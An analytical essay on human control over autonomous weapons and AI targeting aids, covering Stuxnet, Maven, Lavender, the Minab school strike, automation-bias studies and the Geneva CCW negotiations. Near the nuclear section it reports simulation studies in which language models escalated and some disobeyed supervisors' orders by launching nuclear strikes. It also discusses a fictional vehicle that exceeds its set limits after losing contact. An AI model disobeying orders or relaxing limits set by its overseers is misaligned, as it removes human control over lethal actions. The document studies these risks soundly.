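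The convention has other gaps. It bans laying contact mines off an enemy's coast only when the sole purpose is to stop merchant ships, so a government can evade the ban by naming a second purpose. It also refers only to contact mines, so lawyers must rely on custom and general principles to extend its protections to influence mines. The CCW's later protocol on landmines doesn't fill this gap because it excludes anti-ship mines at sea.

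### Stuxnet

Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges used to enrich uranium at Natanz in Iran. Many accounts attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither has acknowledged it. The centrifuges' control network had no internet connection, so nobody outside could reliably direct the worm once it got in.

The designers therefore wrote the target conditions into the code. The security company Symantec found that the main attack code interfered with Siemens industrial controllers only if those controllers operated at least 33 frequency converters, which set the speed of motors. The converters had to come from one of two manufacturers and run at between 807 and 1,210 hertz. Hardly any equipment outside an enrichment plant fits that description. On other computers, the worm copied itself but left industrial machinery alone. It was also programmed to stop spreading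 after 24 June 2012.

The designers limited the damage much better than they limited the spread. Each infected USB stick could pass the worm to only three computers, but the worm also travelled through local networks. By September 2010 Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected machines, some 40 per cent of them outside Iran. The owners of these machines had to remove the worm, and anyone who found a copy could study and reuse the code.

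Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026) give Stuxnet 0.44 out of 1 for human control in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*. The score is a weighted average of how well the state understands the weapon (0.60 for Stuxnet), can predict its actions (0.55), can override it (0.29), has time to intervene (0.35) and can audit it afterwards (0.30). They acknowledge that the weights, which favour override, are only illustrative. They also give low marks where public reporting lacks information, so a secret operation will tend to score badly even if its planners were careful.

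Their pass mark depends on how likely the target is to be civilian. Stuxnet's total score would pass if that chance were below about 23 per cent. But they also require a system to pass on each dimension separately, and the pass mark for override is 0.93 whatever the target. A worm in an isolated network could never reach that, however narrow its target conditions. The override requirement is close to a fixed procedure for every weapon, and the override score leaves out what Stuxnet's designers did well.

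### Orders written in advance

Devitt wants to formalize such preparation in an "advance control directive" that would govern a weapon while nobody can intervene. She models it on the advance care directive in medicine, in which a patient specifies which treatments doctors should withhold if the patient can no longer decide. The control directive would describe the system, the conditions it needs, the missions it may carry out and the commander's goals and tolerance for risk. It would also specify who is responsible for what, and which records the system must keep for later review.

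Lawyers, engineers and simulation experts would help the commander prepare the directive. They would slow down simulations of fast events, such as a cyberattack, and speed up slow ones, such as a long undersea patrol, so that people could judge each step at a human pace. Devitt argues only that justified autonomous weapons should have a directive, not that any particular weapon is justified.

She concedes that medical directives have a poor record. Patients and doctors struggle to foresee how an illness will develop, and a lot of evidence shows that directives often fail to improve the outcomes that matter. She replies that a machine is easier to limit than a person and can't change its mind about the agreement. That answers only part of the problem, because directives also fail when circumstances change. In a hospital, a doctor or relative can interpret the directive, but nobody can do that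 for a weapon out of contact. The commander also signs for a risk to other people, unlike the patient, who consents to a risk to herself.

Wood (2026), a philosopher, makes the stronger claim that limits set before launch can amount to meaningful human control by themselves. On this view, people can control a weapon by writing the rules it follows, even if nobody supervises it after launch. He imagines an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, sound and ground vibration, and can tell tanks from cars but not from heavy farm machinery. Its users could keep it away from farmland, or launch it only at night, when farmers are indoors but enemy tanks are still out.

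The example shows how such control works and how it fails. Farmers often harvest at night when rain is coming, and a family may flee on a tractor at any hour. Wood would reply that careful users find out such things first. He assumes that users act in good faith, and he excludes weapons that keep learning after launch. But his notion of control is so broad that he says someone who fires blindly into the air controls the gun, though negligently. That person has control over the system but almost none over its effects, which are what matter to the people below.

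The 2026 paper also titled *Meaningful Human Command*, by Adam Hepworth and three colleagues, would give the machine more freedom. It builds on mission command, in which officers tell subordinates what to achieve and let them work out how. A machine would receive the commander's intent along with limits, and could delegate parts of its task to other machines.

Hepworth and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional robot vehicle carrying a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander tells it to report back with a recommendation if a change of route would add more than 5 per cent to the journey time. A fallen tree then forces a detour that adds 7 per cent, and the vehicle's message does not get through. The vehicle takes the detour anyway, because the commander wanted above all to save the soldier. The commander approves the decision partway through.

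Most people would want an ambulance to behave like that, but it would be alarming if a weapon exceeded its limits because it had lost contact and inferred that its commander would approve. Limits set in advance matter most when the weapon can't reach anyone, so it shouldn't be able to relax them then. Hepworth and colleagues also accept that people can't always predict such a machine's actions, and want to shape how it makes decisions instead. That may suit logistics, but it is hard to reconcile with the demand that attackers foresee what their weapons will do.

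### The duty to cancel an attack

Additional Protocol I requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or has special protection, or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive. A directive can't fully meet this duty in advance, because the duty is meant for circumstances that planners didn't foresee.

Defenders of these weapons can answer that the duty applies only when a change "becomes apparent", and nothing becomes apparent to a commander who has no contact with the weapon. She can't be at fault for failing to do the impossible. This is a plausible reading of that one sentence, but it would give a commander without a video feed fewer duties than one who had it, which would reward her for knowing less.

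The law limits that escape, because the rule of precautions also covers the choice of weapon. If a drone with a fibre-optic cable could do the job, the commander needs a good reason to send one that will lose contact. She may also learn of a change from another source, such as a patrol radioing that refugees are entering the search area. She can't recall the drone, but she may be able to warn the refugees, send up a relay to restore the link, or shoot the drone down.

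The duty becomes more demanding the longer a weapon is out of contact. A drone with target lock may fly on alone for ten seconds, much like a missile that guides itself to a target a pilot has chosen. A naval mine can outlast the war and will keep attacking ships after a ceasefire unless a timer disables it or someone removes it.

Designers can program a weapon to cancel an attack in some circumstances. A drone could abort if it detects more vehicles than its users expected, or if the target has moved close to a mapped hospital. But an abort rule can miss the same things as the target profile, since both depend on what the sensors can detect. The duty to cancel doesn't seem to prohibit every weapon out of contact, but it means a commander needs strong grounds for believing that nothing important will change before the weapon strikes or shuts down.

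### How the four cases differ

| Weapon | Contact after release | Civilians at risk | Time without human control | What people can still undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strike drone or loitering munition | Often fails near the target | Few on an airfield, many on a road | Seconds with target lock, up to hours if it searches | Nothing after impact; before it, a recall if the link returns |
| Swarm | May reach only some of the drones | As for single drones, but over a wider area | Minutes to hours | Attacks not yet made, by drones still in contact |
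| Sea mine | Usually none | Crews and passengers of passing ships | Days to years | Mines that haven't exploded, by slow and dangerous clearance |
| Stuxnet | Unreliable or none inside the isolated network | Many computer owners, but little risk of injury | Months or longer | Infections, by removing the worm; owners can replace broken machines |

The amount of contact operators have with a weapon is, by itself, a poor measure of its danger. Stuxnet's operators had very little contact with it inside the plant. It spread to civilian computers in many countries, but it seems to have caused almost no physical damage outside its target. A drone that loses its link for ten minutes over a busy road could kill a family. A minefield also has little contact with its operators and lasts far longer than either, but in waters that merchant ships no longer use, it may threaten fewer civilians than the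 drone.

The time a weapon spends out of contact has to be judged together with whether its use can be reversed. A navy can announce where its mines are and later clear them, which makes a long period without contact less dangerous, though it doesn't help a ship that arrives before the warning. Nobody can reverse a drone strike, so the crew has to rely on a short flight, a recent look at the area and a drone that responds safely when it loses its signal.

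## AI that advises commanders, from target lists to nuclear warning

Nobody watches most sea mines once a ship has laid them, but an officer has to approve each strike that a targeting program recommends. That approval may still be a formality, because the officer may have only seconds to give it or may see only what the program displays.

### From raw data to a nomination

A nomination is a proposal to attack a particular person, building or vehicle. Suppose an army's software nominates a warehouse. The process starts with satellite pictures, drone video, intercepted calls and informers' reports. One program puts these on a single map and links the records that seem to concern the same place. Another marks the lorries in the yard as military and compares the warehouse with sites that analysts have already confirmed. The result is often a score, and the warehouse goes on the target list if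 it passes a threshold. Planners, or more software, then rank the list, choose a weapon and estimate how many civilians the blast would reach. A lawyer may review the file before a commander approves or rejects the strike.

People can check the work at every stage, but each check catches different mistakes. An analyst who opens the original pictures may notice that the lorries belong to a bakery. Someone who checks the dates may find that the main record is eight years old. The commander usually sees a summary with coordinates, a picture and an estimate of civilian deaths. If the old record was wrong, everything in the summary may be consistent with the error, giving the commander no reason to suspect it.

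The main American system of this kind is the Maven Smart System, built by Palantir. According to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026), Maven combines satellite imagery, drone feeds, radar data and intercepted signals, classifies targets, recommends weapons and generates strike plans. It uses Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, to rank targets by importance and draft a legal justification for each strike. The drafting is a little worrying, since a legal review is supposed to determine whether an attack is lawful, and a tired lawyer who starts from a fluent argument in favor may not look very hard for reasons the attack would be unlawful.

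Such systems save a lot of labour, but they also leave far fewer people who might notice a mistake. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, report that an American corps using Maven needed 20 people to match a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

Setting the threshold is one of the most important human decisions in the process, especially when the list consists of people. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a territory has a million adults, of whom 20,000 are fighters.

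| Threshold | Fighters the software lists | Civilians it lists | Civilians as a share of the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low: finds 90% of fighters, wrongly flags 1% of civilians | 18,000 | 9,800 | 35% |
| High: finds 60% of fighters, wrongly flags 0.1% of civilians | 12,000 | 980 | 8% |

With the low threshold, the software correctly classifies 99 per cent of civilians, but more than a third of the people on its list are civilians because civilians far outnumber fighters. Whoever chooses the threshold decides roughly how many civilians will be on the list before any officer considers a name.

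### Lavender and the Gospel

The best-known accounts of such lists come from Yuval Abraham, an Israeli journalist who writes for +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner Local Call. In November 2023 he described the Gospel, a system that recommends buildings and other structures in Gaza for attack. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, had said in an earlier interview that the army used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that in the 2021 war its new system produced 100 a day.

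In April 2024 Abraham described Lavender, which he said scored individuals on how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told him that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war. They said the army approved its wide use after checking a sample and finding it right about 90 per cent of the time. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure it was a man. Sources also said the army accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant.

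The Israeli army denied the central claim in a statement that the Guardian published the same day. It said it did not use an AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether a person was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence sources and said its analysts had to examine each target independently.

Relying on a later Washington Post investigation, Kahn and colleagues think that the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected the levels of confidence Israeli commanders were willing to accept. If so, the commanders' choice of threshold mattered more than how quickly operators decided.

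Both sides agree that the army used software to help find targets. The figures of 37,000 names, 90 per cent and 20 seconds come from anonymous officers, and nobody outside the army has published records that would confirm or refute them. The officers had first-hand knowledge and no obvious reason to invent details that reflected badly on themselves, so their account should be taken seriously. However, the 20 seconds came from one officer and may not describe what others did.

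If the figures are right, an army can have more time to check names than the debate about speed suggests. An error rate of 10 per cent over 37,000 names would mean 3,700 people wrongly listed, though not necessarily attacked. Spending ten minutes on each name would take about 6,200 hours, which twenty officers working eight hours a day could finish in 39 days. A ship's crew has three seconds to respond to a missile whatever the navy would prefer, but an army that spends 20 seconds on a name has mostly chosen to do so, since it can check a suspected militant's identity before anyone knows where he is.

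In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) think the software may have contributed to the high civilian death toll in Gaza through the number of targets it found, its limited accuracy, or the moral distance it put between operators and the people they attacked. They point out that anger, loose interpretations of the law and the presence of militants among civilians could also explain the toll. Nobody has separated these causes, and doing so would be hard without the army's records.

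### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. The most detailed account, a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. Military Times, citing United Nations and Iranian officials, reports at least 168.

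The school stood on land that once belonged to a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. By 2017 it was walled off from the compound and had separate entrances, painted walls, a football pitch and its own website. The main American targeting database still listed the site as a Guard facility. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* reports that an American analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to that database.

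Planners then loaded the site into Maven along with many other possible targets. Maven can draw on more than 150 sources of data, and according to Bloomberg's sources, some staff at US Central Command expected it to flag outdated or contradictory information. It is unclear why they expected this, according to *Kako je 'veriga ubijanja' za vojaški cilj izbrala šolo*, from the Slovenian news site 24ur. Palantir said it was not responsible for the data customers put in or for finding faults in their intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software had caused the strike. Palantir has since added functions to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target and look for reasons not to attack.

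The Pentagon's teams for reducing civilian harm might have caught the mistake, but it had cut them by about 90 per cent, according to the Ukrainian outlet Focus, which summarised the Bloomberg investigation. Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody on it reviewed the Minab site.

Officials told Bloomberg that the demand for an overwhelming attack had left less time to finalise the target list. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Avaz's *SAD vjerovatno koristio umjetnu inteligenciju u napadu na školu u Iranu*, a Bosnian report of an article in The Times, puts this at about 42 targets an hour. That is the pace of the strikes and may be a poor guide to the pace of review, because planners would have prepared many of the targets beforehand.

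No published evidence shows that AI chose the school. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, said that people kept final authority over what to attack and when. Former military officials told the news outlet Semafor that humans were to blame because they had fed Maven outdated data. Maven identifies objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, according to Pentagon figures cited by Military Times. That probably had little to do with Minab, where the mistake came from an old database entry, not from software misreading a picture.

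These accounts rest largely on unnamed officials. By late September the Pentagon had not released its report and said the inquiry was continuing. The United States had not publicly accepted responsibility, though United Nations investigators found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime.

The system can still be at fault if humans made the mistake, because the staff who trusted Maven to catch stale records were part of it. But if Cooper's description holds for this strike, a rule requiring human approval would have changed nothing. More software might have helped, because the school was marked on Google Maps and a fairly simple program that compared the target list with public maps could have flagged it for someone to examine.

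### What experiments have measured

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran the largest experiment on how people treat AI advice in a military setting. They surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 each from the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain. Participants judged whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy from features such as the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they did ten timed ones, with seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft whose features were partly or wholly hidden.

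In most rounds, participants then received advice and could change their answer. The experimenters randomly varied whether the advice came from an AI or a human analyst, whether the adviser had finished or was still undergoing extensive testing and training, and whether the advice was right. The control condition had no advice.

Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice, more often in the harder rounds and less often if they had done well during practice. The predicted chance of switching after AI advice was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for people with some, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, while people who know more have learned its limits.

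The curve tracks how often people switched, whether or not the advice was right, so it measures deference and not error. Its expert end includes only the 25 participants who answered both quiz questions about AI correctly, so the fall to 16 per cent is weak evidence of how a trained targeting officer would behave.

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 West Point cadets and compared the results with those of 702 participants from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured mistakes only in the easier rounds, where participants could work out the right answer themselves. The cadets switched to a wrong answer on AI advice in 3.9 per cent of these trials, against 9.0 per cent for the comparison group. In a model restricted to trials where the AI was wrong, the predicted rates were 8.3 and 18.2 per cent.

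The cadets also switched more often when the adviser had finished extensive testing (8.5 per cent of cases) than when it had not (4.6 per cent), while the public barely distinguished between the two. This is probably the most useful result for anyone designing rules, because it suggests that trained people will adjust their trust if given honest information about reliability.

Kahn and colleagues' conclusion that distrust of AI is the more common problem looks less secure. They report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and the public in 45.1 per cent, and describe these as trials in which the advice contradicted the participant's first answer. But they count 516 trials for the cadets, which is close to the number of *all* the easier rounds in which cadets received AI advice (236 cadets, five rounds each, with AI advice in 44 per cent). If they used all those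 rounds, many of the supposed rejections came from cadets who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

The cadets were also students who volunteered to take a 12-minute survey for a small amount of course credit. None of them had been on shift for ten hours, and no commander was waiting for a decision. The experiment couldn't measure errors of omission either, in which people miss something because the software didn't flag it. This kind of error seems to have happened with Minab, where some staff treated the lack of a warning as reassurance.

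Research outside the military suggests something similar. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. The four without it all used experts doing tasks from their own field. Five of the nine used paid online workers who had no stake in the task, and the evidence for bias was much weaker when experts did realistic work. So experts with a reason to be careful do better, but this doesn't show that they would do well when reviewing hundreds of targets a day.

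People may also hesitate more when the decision is more serious. Shany and Shereshevsky cite an experiment by Horowitz and Erik Lin-Greenberg in which national security experts were less likely to start military action when AI, rather than human analysts, had produced the intelligence. They also cite Christopher Whyte's work on cyber conflict, in which users relied on AI more readily when it helped human analysts than when it was the only basis for acting. This would make a system like Maven, which mixes machine output with human intelligence, relatively easy to trust too much.

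### What an approving officer needs

An officer's approval of a target nominated by AI counts as control only if the officer would probably have refused a wrong one. That depends on how much time the officer has, what evidence is available, what is known about the system's errors, and whether the officer can say no.

The time available depends on staffing:

Reviewers needed at any moment = nominations per hour × hours per review

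If a system nominates 42 targets an hour and each takes half an hour to review, an army needs 21 reviewers working around the clock. If it assigns only one, that reviewer has 86 seconds per target, whatever the army's manual requires. A commander whose troops are under fire may have to accept such a short review, but it is much harder to justify when the target is a building that has stood in the same place for ten years.

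Extra time doesn't help a reviewer who can see only the program's summary. She also needs the original images, the date and origin of each record, and any evidence against the program's conclusion. Adding reviewers helps only if they use different evidence. If three reviewers each miss half of all errors independently of one another, all three will miss one error in eight. But they may all miss an error if they rely on the same outdated record, in which case the second and third reviews add no protection.

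The reviewer also needs to know the system's error rate for this kind of target in this kind of place, and how often the underlying records are out of date. Testing the software alone won't reveal this.

An officer may have all of this and still be unable to refuse, because a superior wants a certain number of targets by morning, or because only rejections require a written explanation. A very low rate of refusals is a warning sign, though it could also mean that the list is good. Airports deal with a similar problem by inserting false images of weapons into screeners' X-ray pictures and recording how many they catch. An army could put known mistakes into its target lists, with a safeguard to remove them before any attack, to test how reliably its officers catch them.

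All these requirements could apply to every army and every target, while the number of minutes and the amount of evidence vary with the urgency and the danger to civilians.

### Why the rules stop at weapons

The Geneva definition leaves out programs that only recommend targets, and company rules tend to leave them out too. Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, describes a dispute in which the US government declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" because the company would not drop its ban on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI then reached an agreement with the Pentagon that reportedly bars its AI from independently directing autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control. Neither restriction, as Varella describes them, covers ranking targets for people to approve, and the American military continued to use Claude in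 the war against Iran.

The argument for extending the rules to AI that advises commanders is that civilians face the same danger whether a machine strikes on its own or a person strikes on its recommendation. Exempting advisory systems also gives states a reason to avoid the rules by adding a nominal confirmation step to an autonomous weapon.

Opponents can reply that existing law already binds whoever approves a strike, and that bad intelligence is much older than AI. In 1999 NATO aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, after the CIA got the location of the intended target wrong and military databases failed to record the embassy's move. A rule about AI would not have covered that case. It might also be too broad, since weather forecasts and supply software support military decisions too. Careful drafting can fix some of this, for example by covering only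 software that nominates or ranks targets or estimates civilian harm.

Shany and Shereshevsky object on more philosophical grounds. Humanitarian law permits soldiers to attack lawful targets but never obliges them to, so a soldier can always spare someone. They think this freedom is the best reason to require human control over autonomous weapons, even weapons that follow the law better than people do. An officer who receives advice from software keeps that freedom. He may be under great pressure to agree, but soldiers have always faced pressure, and courts still hold them responsible. Shany and Shereshevsky therefore conclude that their argument doesn't apply to decision support, though they accept that the accuracy of such software raises serious questions.

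The objection assumes that a formal ability to refuse is enough for human control. In Horowitz and Scharre's example, a person who fires whenever a light bulb goes on could also refuse, but hardly anyone thinks that person is in control. Showing mercy also requires information. An officer might spare a man who he can see is carrying a child or has stopped fighting, but he can't do so if all he sees is a row in a table with a score beside it.

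The two kinds of system still need different rules. Limits on flying time can't apply to a program at a headquarters, and a state can't reasonably promise never to use software in intelligence work. But the duty to exercise real human judgement could extend to anyone who approves an attack on a machine's recommendation. If negotiators dropped the word "machine", the duty would also cover a case like Belgrade, and that may be the better solution.

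### The decision to use nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are the best candidate for a rule without exceptions. In a 2022 paper for the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States, Britain and France pledged to keep human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden of the United States and Xi Jinping of China affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the White House. Neither commitment is a treaty, and Russia had not joined either of them.

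In late 2025, the United Nations General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command by a large majority. The United States and Russia voted against it. A government can support human control and still oppose such a resolution. It can argue that it has already made its own pledge, that outsiders cannot check secret systems, or that better software might reduce the danger of a false alarm. The last argument is serious, but it concerns warning systems and gives no reason to let software decide on a launch.

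A fixed rule is easier here than for the ship's gun, and it needs no list of places, target types or time limits. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and no leader has ordered their use in war since 1945, so requiring a human decision barely affects daily operations. A state with missiles on hidden submarines can also wait, since it could retaliate hours or days after an attack. A mistaken launch could kill millions of people, so even slightly reducing its likelihood matters a great deal.

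The main argument for an exception is that an enemy might kill the leaders before they can respond. The Soviet Union built Perimeter for this case, a system that could send launch orders if sensors detected nuclear explosions and the high command had gone silent. Perimeter reportedly still left the final step to a few officers in a bunker, so even the state that came closest to automatic retaliation seems not to have fully automated it.

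The rule does not address how the person who decides comes to believe that an attack is under way. The 2022 pledge covers more than the Lima pledge, because actions critical to "informing" a decision could include warning and advice. But "involvement" is a weak requirement, because an officer who forwards an AI assessment is involved.

In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles and ground radar showed nothing. He also knew the system was new and didn't fully trust it. The cause turned out to be sunlight reflected from clouds.

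A more accurate system might have made its warning harder for him to doubt. Suppose the chance of a real attack is one in 1,000 each year and the system would always detect one. If it also gives a false alarm once every ten years, about 1 per cent of its alarms are real. If AI cuts false alarms to one a century, about 9 per cent are real. Ten alarms in eleven would still be false, but an officer who had never seen an alarm in a whole career would be much more likely to believe it. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier experiments that found people made more errors of this kind with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied.

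Governments are already connecting these systems. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) notes that a 2022 American strategy for linking data across the armed forces plans to include nuclear command and communications. Under that strategy, AI analyses incoming information for commanders. This affects what commanders see, and it would be compatible with a promise that a human decides.

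AI advice can push commanders toward a course of action as well as inform them. Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2024 experiment in which five language models, including GPT-4, played national leaders in simulated crises. All five showed some escalation, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear action, although peaceful actions were more common. In a 2025 study of 12 newer models, some disobeyed their supervisor's orders and launched nuclear strikes, and better reasoning didn't remove the problem. Both studies used games with invented states and models that are now old, so they don't show how often a current model would give such advice to a real government. They are still a reason to test models for this behavior before anyone asks them for options in a crisis.

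Checking compliance would be difficult even for the simple rule. Inspectors under a 1987 treaty measured neutrons to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz point out that no comparable instrument exists for AI. An inspector who examined a command centre's software couldn't know whether it was changed the next day. New START, which limited American and Russian warheads, expired in February 2026, so the two largest nuclear powers have no working treaty with each other to which they could add such inspections.

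States could still make a more specific promise about warning. The United States has long tried to confirm a missile attack with two different kinds of sensor, usually satellites that detect heat and radars on the ground, so that one fault can't produce a convincing alarm. An AI that merges their data into one assessment could undo that protection, because an error in the software would look like agreement between the sensors. Officers would still need to see each sensor's data separately, and nobody should count the program's conclusion as a second source.

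## The common text negotiated in Geneva

Negotiators in Geneva have tried to write one text on human control of non-nuclear weapons that all 128 parties to the CCW can accept. This is harder than agreeing that a person will always decide on a nuclear launch, which only the nine states with nuclear weapons would have to promise one another. The CCW decides by consensus, so one government can block a sentence, and a government that lets a sentence pass may still dislike it or read it differently from everyone else.

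### From eleven principles to a draft

The parties adopted eleven guiding principles in 2019. Under them, humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons, people stay responsible for decisions to use them, and states should check whether new weapons are lawful. On control, the principles refer only to "human-machine interaction", which may take various forms at various stages of a weapon's life and should ensure that its use is lawful. This could cover both an operator ready to press a stop button and a tester who corrected the weapon's software two years before the attack. The principles aren't binding, and a government could probably accept them without changing its practices.

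In 2023 the parties asked the GGE for something more specific, a set of elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". The phrase let states work on the content before deciding whether the instrument would be a treaty protocol, a political declaration or something weaker. The Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, put forward a first draft in 2024 and kept revising it. According to a United Nations transcript, he told the parties in September 2026 that the group had spent 30 days of formal meetings on the task over three years.

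The GGE on LAWS draft of 18 December 2025 banned some autonomous weapons and set rules for the rest. Its central clause stated that "context-appropriate human judgement and control" is needed to keep the use and effects of these weapons lawful. States "should" ensure it through measures such as these:

- a responsible chain of command, in which a person assesses the legal obligations and gives due regard to ethics
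- limits on target types, duration, area and number of engagements, so that the users can anticipate and control the effects
- a bar on the system significantly changing its mission parameters without human intervention, including by learning as it operates
- timely deactivation, or a mechanism by which the weapon destroys or disables itself
- a defined perimeter, and use only against military objects

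The draft also recommended realistic testing, training, displays that operators can understand, and steps to counter automation bias. Under a note at the top, no part of the text had consensus until the whole text did, so a state could accept a clause in December and still reject it in September.

Acheson (2026) reports in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* that observers, who include campaign groups and states outside the CCW, were cautiously optimistic but still had some concerns. By July the list of measures had shrunk to four. The ICRC urged states to keep these four as practical guidance on how people exercise judgement and control, and continued to call for a ban on weapons that target people.

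### Four linked paragraphs

The final session opened on 31 August 2026. In den Bosch reminded delegates that they had to produce a set of elements, "Nothing less, but also nothing more", as another transcript from the United Nations (2026) records. Most of the argument about control concerned four paragraphs, numbered 35 to 38 in the version he put on the screen. (The numbers changed later, when he deleted an earlier paragraph.)

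| Paragraph | The chair's proposal | What delegations disputed |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | Users must comply with applicable international law, in particular humanitarian law | Whether to mention any law besides humanitarian law |
| 36 | Control and human judgement are needed. People exercise control directly or indirectly, provided they determine from the attack's anticipated effects that it will be lawful | Whether a judgement before launch is enough |
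| 37 | Control and judgement depend on factors such as the operational context and the weapon's characteristics | Whether "context" lets armed forces lower the standard |
| 38 | Measures: chain of command, limits on effects, human approval of changed mission parameters, deactivation | Whether every weapon needs all of them |

The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), another machine-generated transcript, covers an afternoon of debate on these paragraphs. The speakers mostly proposed wording, so the transcript shows what they wanted rather than what the group adopted.

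Many delegations treated the four paragraphs as a package and would concede a point in one in return for a gain in another, so single concessions are hard to interpret. Norway, for example, was willing to accept a phrase it disliked as long as the sentences around it kept the substance of human control.

### Acting after launch

Ireland proposed that people must make the necessary legal judgement and keep the capacity to give effect to it "throughout the operation of the system". Singapore objected that this seemed to require constant human control, which contradicts the idea of an autonomous weapon. It also thought the requirement was impossible to meet. In air defence, threats arrive within seconds, and nobody has the mental capacity to intervene meaningfully in that time.

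Finland added that every weapon has a point after which nobody can abort the attack, and said it could accept Ireland's proposal without the last phrase.

Norway broadly supported Ireland. It read the wording to mean that whenever the law requires a judgement, people must be able to apply the result to the weapon at that moment, and it denied that this meant constant control. Norway said one determination before activation may be enough, but not always, because circumstances change and Additional Protocol I requires constant care to spare civilians.

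Singapore's example is a stronger objection to Ireland's exact words than to Norway's reading of them. The crew of a ship's gun judge the situation before they switch on the automatic mode, and they can switch it off when the raid ends or an airliner approaches. They can't intervene in the last three seconds, but they don't normally need to make a new legal judgement in that time. The proposal would be much harder to meet with a drone that searches for hours without a radio link, because the commander can't recall it if circumstances change.

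A lot of the disagreement came from delegations picturing different weapons. During the session, UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, offered four morning workshops where delegates could work through realistic missions and the legal questions they raise, according to the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2026).

Pakistan objected to the chair's wording, particularly the words "provided they determine". It argued that a state could satisfy the paragraph by predicting in good faith that an attack would be lawful, regardless of its ability to constrain the weapon afterwards. The determination would then replace control. Pakistan distinguished between care, which is a standard of conduct, and capacity, which is an ability to act. For example, a commander who checks everything and then launches a drone that nobody can recall has taken care but has no capacity to constrain the drone after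 launch.

Israel objected to the same words for the opposite reason. It thought they might require a human determination for each use, although people can also exercise control earlier, through the weapon's design and operating limits. Israel wanted the paragraph to require only that the use be lawful, without prescribing how people decide. Under that wording, any lawful result would count as control, even one reached by luck. The person who fires whenever a light bulb goes on would meet that requirement if only enemy tanks happened to be in the way.

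The United States took up Ireland's concern that a long time may pass between the human judgement and the strike. It proposed measures to redirect, suspend or cancel an engagement, or otherwise to monitor the weapon and intervene, "to the extent feasible". Existing CCW protocols use "feasible" to mean practically possible in the circumstances, taking account of humanitarian and military considerations.

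This compromise is sensible for the gun, and it would require a drone crew with a working link to use that link. But a state can make intervention infeasible years earlier by buying drones without a link. Unless the duty also applies to design and purchase, the exception favours the weapons that need the most scrutiny.

Sri Lanka took the strictest position, calling "indirect" control a loophole that would let machines attack without real-time supervision. It acknowledged the practical difficulties, however, and said it was open to compromise. Most other speakers accepted indirect control in some form. Most sea mines would not have met the text's standard if it had required direct control.

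### A new duty or an old one

Israel said that judgement and control are not themselves a rule of humanitarian law, only possible means of complying with it. Australia agreed, as did Türkiye in its statement of 4 September. According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye rejected constant control and also said that the references to control and human judgement set no legal standard beyond existing law.

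Türkiye went further, saying that "must" in the text binds each state only as far as that state's own obligations go. It isn't a party to Additional Protocol I, which contains the detailed rules on precautions. It also declined to treat the text as evidence of customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty. If each state's existing obligations limit what the text requires of it, the text doesn't set a single standard. The same sentence may require more of Norway than of Türkiye, even if both use identical drones.

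The ICRC also said it was asking for nothing new, but it reads existing law as more demanding. It told delegates that the law doesn't necessarily require direct control over a weapon. In its view, though, the existing rules on attacks do require people to control the weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, because users must be able to anticipate, direct and limit those effects.

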